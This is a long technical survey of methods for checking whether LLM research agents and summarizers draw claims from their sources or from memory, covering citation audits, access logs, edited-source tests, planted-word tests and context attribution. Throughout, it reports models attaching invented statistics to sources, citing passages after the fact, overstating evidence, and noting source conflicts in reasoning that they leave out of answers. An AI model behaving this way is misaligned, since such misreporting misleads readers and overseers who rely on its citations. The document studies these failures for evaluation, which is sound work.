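MS-Agent had half of AI-Q's recall but probably hallucinated less. Its recall was low partly because its reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the web pages those notes were based on. TrajectoryKit, which runs entirely on a small model, often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

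In AI-Q's reports, 84.7% of the errors came from the orchestrator and 14.8% from the researcher. But when Hirsch and colleagues tested each agent separately, the researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences, the orchestrator in 30.9%, and the planner in 22.0%. Many of the researcher's mistakes never reached the report. The method also traces each error back from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds, so if both agents mishandled a claim, it attributes the error only to the orchestrator. In MS-Agent, errors came about equally from the orchestrator (52.6%) and the reporter (47.4%), and in TrajectoryKit they all came from the orchestrator.

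The parts that condensed or quoted one document at a time were the most reliable. AI-Q's extracts from single pages had problems in 3.8% of cases, compared with 62.0% of sentences in its summaries of several search results. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator these extracts instead of the researcher's notes, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1% on a larger set of 50 tasks. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by the same amount. The standard errors for recall are three to four points, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

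In one example from Hirsch and colleagues, AI-Q's orchestrator wrote a sentence about a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for food safety. Nothing the orchestrator had received supported two parts of that sentence, but the cited page does discuss some of those points. Hirsch and colleagues take this as a sign of the model's prior knowledge of the subject. A judge given only the sentence and the cited page could have accepted those points as properly sourced.

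### What access logs add

Hirsch and colleagues could find that case because they had a log of what each agent received. Simpler logs, which list only the pages an agent opened, are also informative.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that agents seldom open the pages they cite. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, the agents relied on search result excerpts, which had a median length of 585 characters for Luna. Excerpts that short can leave out the evidence for a claim. When Chaganti increased the text shown from each retrieved source from 400 to 1,500 characters, the share of cited claims with support rose from 45% to 58%.

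Logs can also show how an agent found a page. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 220 investment-research questions and let them search the web. When an agent tried to open a page whose domain hadn't appeared in an earlier search, the researchers concluded that the model had supplied the address from memory. This was true of 26.7% of the pages Claude Fable 5 tried to open, and about half that share for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8. The share was below 5% for every other model, and zero for Gemini 3.6 Flash in 1,093 attempts. The models often went straight to well-known sites, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission's. Addresses supplied from memory failed more often than those found by searching, because the model had made them up or the site blocked automated visitors.

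These agents were free to use the web, so they broke no rule. Fable remembered where to look but may then have read the page and used it, so the 26.7% doesn't mean that a quarter of its claims came from memory. The method could also miss some remembered addresses, because once a domain has come up, it counts every later page on that domain as found by searching.

With a log of all the text an agent received, evaluators can also look for claims that none of it supports. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) did something similar with chat histories donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and with controlled tests of the same companies' models. They split the answers into claims and compared them with the pages in the search results. At least 15% to 20% of claims matched nothing the search had returned. On ChatGPT,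 these claims scored lower for factual accuracy than claims with a supporting citation (2.84 against 3.47 out of 5). The researchers suggest that the unmatched claims came from the models' memory, although some pages may have changed before they were collected.

Another 14% to 53% of claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok matched a page that the search had returned but the answer never cited. Amani and colleagues treat this as poor attribution. The match could also be coincidence, because a claim can come from the model's training data and also appear on a page in its search results.

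| What the log shows | What follows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened a page outside the permitted set | It broke the restriction | Whether the page affected the summary |
| The agent received no text from a page it cites | The citation isn't faithful | Where the claim came from |
| Nothing the agent received supports a claim | The claim is an unsupported addition or a misreading | Which of the two it is |
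| The agent received a permitted passage that supports a claim | It could have used the passage | Whether it did |

When the permitted sources are all in the prompt, the last row applies to every supported claim. Checking a log can then confirm that the model opened no other documents, but not that it avoided relying on memory.

### What complete citations certify

If a summary has 100% citation recall, all the cited passages are in the permitted sources, and the checker made no mistakes, then the permitted sources support every statement and a reader can verify each one. If citation precision is also 100%, the reader won't waste time on irrelevant passages.

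Citations are most likely to be incomplete when a claim depends on several documents. Buchmann and Gurevych give the example of a question about a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that the capital is Kinshasa, and another reports a coup there on March 28, 2004. A full citation needs both, but models tend to cite the document that contains the answer and omit those that lead to it. On multi-step questions that GPT-5.2 answered correctly, it cited 87.0% of the necessary documents, compared with 100% on questions that needed only one. If a model omits the document about Kinshasa, a reader can't tell whether it recalled the capital or read it and didn't cite it.

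Good citations aren't a sign that the model relied on the documents, either. In the same tests, on one set of multi-step questions, models cited more completely when the relevant information was probably in their training data. On two simpler sets, the effect varied by model. Knowing the answer may help a model find the passages that confirm it.

A summary can also have a supporting citation for every conclusion and still misrepresent the sources as a whole. Singha Roy and colleagues call this smoothing. For example, an agent might report that one method works better than another and cite a paper that supports this, even though other papers it cites report the opposite or an advantage only under certain conditions. For each conclusion in a report, the researchers collected evidence for and against it from all the cited documents, and a language model scored how far the conclusion overstated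 that evidence. Across seven systems and four datasets, the model rated between 22% and 93% of conclusions as materially overstated. The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator who checked a sample of those ratings agreed with only 62% of them.

Giving the agents the full text of the documents they had cited and instructions to match their claims to the evidence reduced the overstated share from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either alone helped much less.

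## Did the model take a claim from the source or from memory?

An edited-source test shows whether a claim came from the source or from memory by changing the source and running the model again. Suppose an evaluator changes the Golden Gate Bridge's opening year in the source from 1937 to 1941. If the new summary gives 1941, the model took the year from the source, and if it still gives 1937, the year came from memory. Citations and entailment checks can't show this because they only compare the finished text with a source.

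The test doesn't require access to a model's weights, so it also works on commercial models. Its main weakness is that it only shows what the model does when the source conflicts with the model's memory, and in most real summaries the two match.

### Swapping names in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues ran an early version of the test in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They took questions whose answer was a name, date or number, replaced that answer throughout the passage, and asked the model again. In one passage, the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", but the model still answered "Germany".

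The researchers kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. They summarized the results as a memorization ratio:

*M* = *pₒ* / (*pₒ* + *pₛ*)

Here *pₒ* is how often the model gives the original answer after the edit, and *pₛ* is how often it gives the substitute. The ratio ignores all other answers. If a model gives the original answer 10 times in 100, the substitute 40 times and something else 50 times, its ratio is 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. Other answers were common in these tests. In a sample of 40 from ordinary swaps, nearly half were inventions that appeared nowhere in the passage.

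These models were small by current standards, with 60 million to 11 billion parameters. On questions like those in the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest. But training on edited passages cut the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% on one test set, so a large model doesn't have to behave this way.

A low ratio doesn't always mean that a model relies on its sources. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the model may never have known the original answer, so it had nothing to fall back on. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that models leaned toward the original answer when only some of the passages had been edited, so an evaluator with several permitted documents has to change the fact in every one that gives it. Even with all the passages edited, the paper reports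 that 2% to 15% memorization remained.

### From questions to cited claims

Abbas and colleagues adapted the test to answers with citations. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. A program looks for a value, usually a year or another number, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It skips values that also appear in the question, because the model could copy those from there.
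3. The program replaces the value throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false one. By default, it moves years by 18 to 40 years.
4. The model answers the same question again.
5. If the new answer gives the false value, the claim counts as coming from the source. If it gives the original value, the claim counts as coming from memory. The program discards cases it can't decide, mostly answers with neither value.

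For example, when the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, which shows that the model took the year from the passages. For a question about who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, the program had changed the film's year to 1952, but the model gave the correct year, 1977, and cited three passages for it.

The main test used 800 questions from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions that call for long answers. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the edit, not random variation, caused any change in an answer.

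| Model | Claims from memory | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, although the differences between the three largest are uncertain. Model family seems to matter at least as much as size, since Llama's rate was almost twice that of the Qwen model closest in size.

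Nobody has shown that the trend continues in current frontier models, which are much larger and follow instructions better. In Jeripity Venkata's simpler test, the five newer models almost always kept to the document when told to, which is a reason not to apply these rates to them.

Readers couldn't have identified which claims came from a model's memory by looking for missing citations. The four models above 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of those claims, about the same share as for claims from the source.

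### How far to move a date

The size of the edit has a large effect on the result. Abbas and colleagues tested two models with three sizes of change:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The same model answering the same questions has a memory rate of either 4.6% or 16.3%. If a source says that a bridge opened in 1787, a reader has good reason to suspect a misprint, and a model has the same reason not to repeat the date. In an extreme case, Longpre and colleagues replaced a number with a name or place, and their model's memorization ratio was at least 83% on questions similar to its training data.

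Abbas and colleagues therefore describe the rate as a measure of resistance to evidence that contradicts the model's memory. They consider the smallest edits the best test of where a claim came from, because there is little reason to reject a date that is only a few years off. Under a source-only instruction, though, returning to the date from memory is still a violation.

The prompt also affects the rate. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 5.4% with no worked examples of cited answers in the prompt and 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

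### The value left in the title

The first version of the protocol changed the text of each passage but not the title, so a passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" might have 2029 in its text. A model could read 2016 in the title, and the program would wrongly record the answer as coming from memory. In 31% to 95% of the cases first labeled as memory, the true value was still visible in a title or in the question.

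Correcting this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2% and Llama's from 22.3% to 15.7%. On QAMPARI, a dataset of questions with many answers, Qwen's rate fell from 16.2% to 2.4%. The uncorrected rates were all between 12% and 22%, and the researchers at first took this consistency for a real finding.

Human labeling exposed the problem in an early round, when people disagreed with 18 of 97 automatic labels, 15 of them because of the titles. Similar leaks are probably harder to find in the source documents for a summary, because these often imply a fact without stating it. If the evaluator changes the year in the note but a second permitted document mentions that the bridge turned 89 in 2026, a model can still work out 1937. The test would then count proper use of the sources as reliance on memory.

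After the correction, three annotators who couldn't see the automatic labels judged 120 answers by Qwen2.5-14B. Their majority verdict matched the label 82.8% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other in 75% to 81% of cases. In 15 of the 20 disagreements with the label, the model had repeated the false value but objected to it. The program counted these claims as coming from the source, while the annotators attributed them to memory. The program's label seems more defensible, since the false value appeared only in the passages. The annotators judged only one model's answers, so the labels for the other five may be more or less reliable.

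### Why did the entailment checker fail?

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an entailment checker could identify claims that came from memory without a second run of the model. Its AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 across the six models, about the same as guessing, and three other checkers did little better. The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the check passes even though the claim didn't come from the cited passage.

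That doesn't explain the result, because the program had removed the original value from every passage in this experiment, so the passages did not agree with the claims from memory. Qwen2.5-7B attached citations to all 35 of its claims from memory, and none of the cited passages contained the claimed value. For claims from the source, 96.5% of the cited passages contained it.

A program that searched the cited passage for the number would have caught all 35 claims and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the others, for an AUROC of about 0.98. On the same passages, the entailment checker had an AUROC of 0.53. It gave the claims from memory a higher average support score than the others (0.33 against 0.21).

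The experiment therefore shows that these checkers miss changed numbers. This may be because the passages' wording was otherwise similar, a weakness that Godbole and Jia found in other checkers. The low average for claims from the source suggests that the checkers were also bad at recognizing real support. All four were general-purpose entailment models, and a stronger checker might have done much better.

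The researchers' argument holds for unedited sources, because a checker sees the same source and summary whether the model read 1937 in the source or recalled it. But if the date in the source is edited, a summary that gives the remembered date no longer matches the source. A checker that detects changed values could improve the test by handling facts that a program can't match word for word.

### Planting words in another passage

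Another test leaves the facts unchanged and checks whether a citation changes when it shouldn't. The published version of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) proposes two conditions for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its answer or reach the same answer some other way. If someone adds irrelevant text elsewhere and the answer stays the same, the citation should also stay the same.

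Wallat and colleagues left the first condition to future work and tested the second by adding words to documents. They had Command R+, a model trained to cite documents, answer a question, then copied a short phrase from its answer into a document the model hadn't cited for that phrase. They then ran the model again to see whether it cited the altered document. For example, they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model cited that passage alongside two genuine ones.

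The model cited the doctored document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These figures include only answers in which the original phrase appeared again. The paper presents the 57% (273 of 476 such answers) as the share of citations lacking faithfulness. Counting all 702 attempts lowers it to 39%.

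Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control. They compared how often the model cited a passage with and without the planted words:

effect of planting = *P*(cites the passage | words planted) − *P*(cites the passage | no words planted)

The control can reverse the apparent result. In one version, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited 100% of these passages, because the researchers had chosen only passages it cited. With them, it cited 79% to 90% somewhere in its new answer, which would look like a very strong effect if there were no control.

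The main version of the experiment used passages that the model had retrieved but not cited. The control rate is zero for these passages, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt and the model produces its original answer. The model moved its citation to the doctored passage for 14.8% of claims on HAGRID, 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 2.9% on RAGTruth. It is unclear why the rate was lower on RAGTruth, because its answers are longer and it uses web pages other than Wikipedia, while the other three datasets use Wikipedia passages.

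These rates are far below 57%, and the citation rules may explain part of the difference. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could cite the doctored document alongside the genuine ones. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, so a sentence that cited the doctored passage could not also cite the genuine one. They also counted every claim, whether or not the planted words appeared again.

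Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from this Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. None of the agents cited detectably more faithfully than the original model. Their rates differed from its rates by −1.6 to +4.3 percentage points, and the only statistically significant change was for the worse. R-Search's rate on RAGTruth was 5.9%, compared with the original model's 2.9%. The study would probably have detected a change of seven points, but it could have missed smaller ones. It also gave the agents fixed passages, so the result may not apply when they search for themselves.

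### What a moved citation shows

The planting test shows how a model chooses its citations, not where it got the answer. In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead.

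The cartoon summary can't have been the original source of the answer. The model may have read Ledger's name in the article or remembered it, and then chosen a citation by matching words. It would fail the test in either case, while a model that always recalled its answers from memory but chose citations carefully would pass. A planting rate of 14% is therefore evidence that citations are an unreliable record of where claims came from, but it doesn't mean that 14% of claims came from memory.

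Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that moving the citation to the doctored passage could also count as obeying an instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words are in that passage. They didn't review cases by hand to see how often this more charitable reading fits.

Wallat and colleagues tested whether the doctored documents were enough to produce the answer. When Command R+ received only the doctored document, it reproduced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases. With documents it had originally cited, it did so in at least 30%. Most doctored documents probably didn't support the claim, but the low figure for genuine citations shows that any change to the documents could change the model's answers.

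### Models that notice the edit

Edited-source tests are harder to interpret when the model detects a problem in the source. Qwen2.5-14B gave both the edited and original values and flagged a problem with the source in 140 cases, about a quarter of its answers. The 7-billion-parameter version did this once. In one case, the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029. The larger model repeated the date but added that it seemed unusually high and could be an error.

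Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the source. Leaving them out would raise the larger model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20%. Smaller edits lead to fewer objections, but 43 answers still contained one when the program moved dates by only two to five years.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, chose 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that five frontier models could already answer reliably. They generated documents arguing for a wrong answer to each question and gave these to the models. In multiple-choice tests, which also included two older sets of false documents, the models pointed out the conflict between the document and their remembered answer in about a third of their responses. When they did, they were much more likely to keep the remembered answer.

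Models objected less often to more plausible documents. When Luo and colleagues gave them practical tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from the document, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. When answering multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B also noted conflicts in their reasoning that they left out of their answers. An evaluator who sees only the answer may therefore wrongly assume that the model didn't notice the edit.

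Output is also harder to label when the model objects to the source. Zahraei and colleagues describe several ways a model can depart from a source that contradicts its memory, besides replacing the false claim with the true one. It may change "confirmed" to "claims", insert its own judgment, or report the source's figure and then correct it. A summary might read, "The note claims the bridge opened in 1941, but it opened in 1937." The first clause accurately reports the source and the second draws on memory, so they need separate labels.

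One remedy is to tell the model in advance that some facts are false. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) includes a prompt that gives this warning and tells the model to express every claim exactly as given. That may prevent objections, but it also changes what the test measures, because a model that uses only its sources after the warning might not do so in ordinary use.

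### What the test leaves out

The protocol covers only claims with a value that a program can find and replace. About 70% of the ASQA answers contained one, compared with 16.5% of long explanations from the ELI5 dataset and 21.8% of answers on QAMPARI. Between 19% and 24% of the ASQA cases with such a value were undecidable, usually because the second answer contained neither the old value nor the new one. If memory plays a larger or smaller role in those cases than in the others, the published rates are inaccurate.

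Summaries also contain claims about causes, and they involve choices about what to mention first or leave out. These are harder to edit. An evaluator could rewrite the note to say that an earthquake, rather than corrosion, damaged the steel, but would also have to change every related detail.

A deeper limitation is that following an edit doesn't show where the model got the original claim. Abbas and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions without any passages, to see whether it already knew the values. Combining the two tests gives four groups:

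| | Followed the edited passages | Kept the original value |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the original value without passages | 191 | 29 |
| Did not | 199 | 6 |

The 199 claims in the lower left are the clearest cases. For each one, the model apparently didn't know the value and changed its answer when the passages changed, so it almost certainly took its first answer from the original passages.

The 191 claims above them, 45% of the total, are ambiguous. The model had the value in memory but followed the passages when the two disagreed. Before the edit, the two agreed, so the model could have used either or both. Similarly, a model that writes 1941 after the note changes may still have taken 1937 from memory the first time and only checked it against the note. The test shows which source a model follows when the two conflict, but it may behave differently when they agree.

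For the six claims in the lower right, the model repeated the original value, although the passages no longer contained it and the model hadn't given it when asked directly. Failing to answer without the passages therefore doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorized the answer. Other details in the passages may have helped it recall the value, or the program may have missed a clue.

### Facts the model could not have known

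The ambiguity largely disappears when the model can't know a fact without the source. Suppose *r* is the chance that the model took a fact from the source, and *g* is the chance that it would get the fact right without it. If the model always reports correctly what it reads, then the chance that a correct claim came from the source is

*P*(source | correct) = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*g*)

Let *r* be 50%. For the bridge's opening year, *g* is close to 1 because the date is so well known. A correct claim then leaves the chance that the model took it from the source at about 50%, so it isn't evidence either way. For a yes-or-no fact that the model has to guess, *g* is 0.5 and the chance rises to 67%. For the invented repair cost of $6.4 million, *g* might be one in a thousand, and the chance rises to 99.9%. A claim's support in the source is therefore strong evidence that the model took it from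 there when the fact is both unfamiliar and specific.

An evaluator can get such facts from documents written after the model's training ended, or from private ones such as an unpublished case file. The model must have no search tool that could find the facts elsewhere. New documents also contain old or predictable information, such as the year a bridge opened, so the argument applies to individual facts and not to everything in a new document.

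Inventing the facts gives more control. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses short passages about made-up people, places and organizations to test a method for storing documents in a model's weights. The researchers first check that the base model answers questions about the passages no better than chance. In another test, they make two copies of a passage that differ in one invented fact and ask the same question about both.

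The same design would work for summaries. One version of the note could put the repair cost at $6.4 million and another at $5.9 million. If each summary gave the figure from its own version, the model must have taken it from the note. Neither figure contradicts anything the model learned in training, so this avoids the main problem with changing a famous date, which is that the model may dispute the change.

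However, a model may handle unfamiliar documents differently from familiar ones. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictional versions of every article by replacing its names, numbers and dates. Searches confirmed that the new names didn't belong to anything real, and rules kept the details consistent so that, for example, the dead and injured still added up to the total casualties. Annotating the articles took about 200 hours.

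All nine models did worse on the fictional versions. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers had changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' mistakes on these questions came from giving the real-world answer. Familiarity seems to help models understand a document even when they don't answer from memory.

Models may use memory more often on real documents than that low figure suggests, because an article in which every name has changed contains little that would help the model recall the real answer. Tighidet and colleagues also tested versions in which only some of the details were fictional. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details approached half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. Mixing real and invented facts apparently makes the task harder, probably because they conflict.

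If a model reports every invented figure correctly, it can use a source, but it may not do so when it already knows the subject. An evaluator can come closer to testing this by adding a few invented details to a document on a familiar topic, such as the repair costs in the note about the bridge. The details must not contradict anything the model is likely to know. If the summary reports them correctly, the model read at least those parts of the note, although it may still have recalled the bridge's opening year from memory.

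## Can removing parts of the source show where a sentence came from?

An edited-source test shows what a model does when its source and its memory conflict. Deleting text from the source avoids that conflict. If deleting a passage makes a sentence much less probable, the passage influenced that sentence. Researchers call this approach context attribution, and it scores each part of the input by its influence on the sentence.

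Scores based on removing parts of the source are good at finding influential passages but poor at identifying claims that came from the model's memory. When Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods, those that delete single passages had an average AUROC of about 0.6. The best methods reached 0.79 by deleting all the passages and looking at one word.

### Leaving out one passage

In leave-one-out attribution, an evaluator takes a sentence that the model has already written and computes how probable that exact sentence is, first with the full documents in the prompt and then with one passage missing. The model doesn't write anything new. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of passage *sᵢ* as

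*τᵢ* = log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C*) − log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C* without *sᵢ*)

where *R* is the response, *Q* the request and *C* the documents. With natural logarithms, a score of 0 means that the deletion had no effect, 0.7 that it halved the probability, and 6.9 that it made the response a thousand times less probable. To score one sentence of a longer summary, Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the preceding text fixed and use only the probability of that sentence.

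Suppose a model summarizes the note about the Golden Gate Bridge and begins, "Repairs to the Golden Gate Bridge cost $6.4 million." The probabilities in this and later bridge examples are invented.

| Deleted from the note | Probability of the sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | |
| Sentence 1 (the steel and the opening year) | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| Sentence 2 (the repair cost) | 0.0002 | 6.9 |
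| Sentence 3 (the inspection cost) | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Sentence 2 gets the highest score because it contains the figure. Sentence 1 also matters, since it names the bridge.

Now suppose that a second permitted document also says the repairs cost $6.4 million.

| Deleted | Probability of the sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | |
| The figure in the note | 0.36 | 0.1 |
| The figure in the second document | 0.38 | 0.05 |
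| Both | 0.0004 | 6.9 |

The model relied on these two passages, because it could not have gotten the figure anywhere else. Yet each one scores about as low as the irrelevant sentence in the first table, because the other still supplies the figure when one is removed. This probably happens often when a model summarizes several reports of the same event.

The model's memory can replace a deleted passage in the same way, as with the bridge's opening year. An evaluator can discover a second source passage by deleting both passages, but can't delete the model's memory.

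### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to estimate the effects of many deletions at once:

1. Split the documents into parts, usually sentences.
2. Keep or delete each part at random, with equal probability, and compute the probability *p* of the original response. Repeat this with new random deletions, for example 32 times.
3. Convert each probability to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit and is therefore easier for a linear model to predict.
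4. Fit a linear model that predicts this value from which parts were present. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes small weights to zero.
5. Use the weights as scores.

Setting most weights to zero makes sense because a sentence usually depends on only a few parts of the documents. It also keeps the number of trials low. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Even so, scoring a response takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it.

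Random deletion partly solves the problem of repeated facts. In the example with two documents, about a quarter of the trials would delete both copies of the repair cost, so the linear model would give each copy a weight of about 3.7, or half of their joint effect.

The problem returns when there are more copies. A copy makes a difference only in trials that delete all the others. If five passages gave the figure, each would get one sixteenth of the joint effect, and LASSO might reduce that to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect a linear model to fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest setting aside a few trials to check how well the linear model predicts their results.

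Deleting part of a source can also change the meaning of what remains. If a text says, "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco," deleting the middle sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie.

Removing parts of the source may also fail to show where a statement came from if the statement follows from something the model has already written. In the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the age may not depend directly on any part of the source, because the model can calculate it from the previous sentence.

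The same thing happens on a larger scale in agents that take notes before they write. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. Ordinary attribution gives the highest score to a cancellation confirmation that doesn't mention insurance. But the promise depended on an earlier decision about eligibility, which depended on the customer's health reason and a booking record.

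The method applies attribution repeatedly. It first finds the messages that influenced the agent's promise, then the messages that influenced those, until it reaches something the agent didn't write. Repeating attribution raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. However, the method keeps the highest-scoring message at each step, so it would probably also produce a path for a claim the agent had remembered.

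### Influence without support

A leave-one-out score measures how much deleting a passage changed the probability of a sentence, for one model and one prompt. It doesn't show that the passage supports the sentence. If the model misreports the repair cost as $900,000, for example, the sentence about inspections will get a high score.

Context attribution is a useful addition to a support check. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B evaluate its own answers, given either the whole context or only the parts that ContextCite had scored highest. It identified wrong answers better with only the high-scoring parts.

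A passage can also get a high score without supplying a claim's content. Suppose a summary of the note begins, "The Golden Gate Bridge is 1.7 miles long." Deleting the sentence that names the bridge would make this opening much less probable, so that sentence would get a high score. But it supplied only the subject of the claim. The length isn't in the note, so it must have come from the model's training.

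### Faster estimates

Leave-one-out needs one pass through the model for every passage, plus one for the full documents. Liu and colleagues speed this up in three main ways. They reuse calculations for the text before the deleted passage, which makes the process about 1.6 times as fast. They delete whole paragraphs first, then examine individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. They also use a smaller model from the same family to compute the scores for the larger model's response. Together, these methods can make the process more than 300 times as fast.

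The smaller model's scores are usually close to the larger model's. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one, and a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. But smaller models have probably memorized fewer facts. If only the large model has memorized when a bridge opened, the small model's scores will overstate how much the large one relied on the source. A high correlation across all sentences could hide such cases, which are the ones that matter for determining where a sentence came from.

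Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that the number of model evaluations needn't grow with the length of the documents. Their method reduces a passage's influence gradually instead of deleting it, using a weight from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (completely hidden). It varies many weights at once in random directions, measures how this affects the response's probability and its rates of change, and uses these measurements to estimate the effect of hiding each passage separately.

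The proof relies on a condition called stability. A function's response to changes in the weights can be written as a series, with a linear term, a quadratic term and so on. Stability requires the later terms, which include interactions between passages, to shrink quickly. If it holds, the method estimates all the leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to *ε*, with 99% probability, using a number of evaluations proportional to

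√log(1/*ε*) / *ε*

The number of passages doesn't appear in this formula, but accuracy does. Increasing accuracy by reducing *ε* from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many evaluations, and each one takes more computation than an ordinary pass through the model. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method that gets the same kind of information from each evaluation can reduce the number of evaluations by more than a constant factor.

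The method was tested on Llama 3.2 1B with a prompt of 12 short passages, one of which contained the answer. The first four terms of the series shrank, as stability requires, but this doesn't show that they would shrink for larger models or longer documents. With only 12 passages, computing every value directly might be faster.

Sketching reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out but doesn't change what it measures. If two passages contain the same fact, an accurate estimate will still give both a score near zero.

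### Removing all the sources

An evaluator can avoid the problem of repeated passages by removing all the documents at once. The evaluator then compares what the model would write when given the sources to what it would write from memory alone.

Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *ConSens*, make this comparison over a whole answer. They first discard words that appear in the question and common words such as "a" and "and", because the documents are unlikely to affect those much. For each remaining word, they calculate its perplexity, which is 1 divided by its probability. If *P*_E is the average perplexity with an empty context and *P*_C the average with the documents, their formula simplifies to

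ConSens = (*P*_E − *P*_C) / (*P*_E + *P*_C)

The score ranges from −1 to 1. A high score means the documents made the answer more probable, and a score near or below zero means they didn't.

In their example, the question is what David Baker is known for, and the answer is that he "is a biochemist and computational biologist". Without any context, the perplexities of "biochemist", "computational" and "biologist" are 4,814, 7,117 and 1.6, for an average of 3,978. With a sentence saying that Baker designs proteins, they are 264, 294 and 1.7, and the average falls to 186. The score is (3,978 − 186) / (3,978 + 186), or 0.91. With a sentence about a footballer named David Baker instead, the score is −0.94.

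ConSens had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 in three tests of its own, but these tests don't show how well it identifies where an answer came from. In the first, ChatGPT answered questions about Wikipedia passages either with or without seeing them. Answers written without the passage probably contained different details, so checking whether the passage supported each answer could also distinguish the two groups. A language model that only checked support had the same AUROC as ConSens on this test, 0.92.

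Vankov and colleagues calculated the scores with Llama 3.2 1B, although ChatGPT and GPT-4o had written the answers. This is practical because an evaluator can use a small open model to score a commercial model's answer. But the scores measure what the small model could have written without the documents, which is weak evidence of what GPT-4o remembered.

### Looking at one word

Averaging the change in probability over a sentence can hide where a particular fact came from. Suppose a model summarizing a note writes, "The bridge opened in 1937." Without the note, it might not have mentioned the opening, so removing the note makes the whole sentence less probable. But once the model has written "The bridge opened in", it may still be able to supply the year from memory. Comparing the probability of "1937" after those words, with and without the note, tests whether the model needed the note for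 the date, separately from whether it needed the note to bring up the opening.

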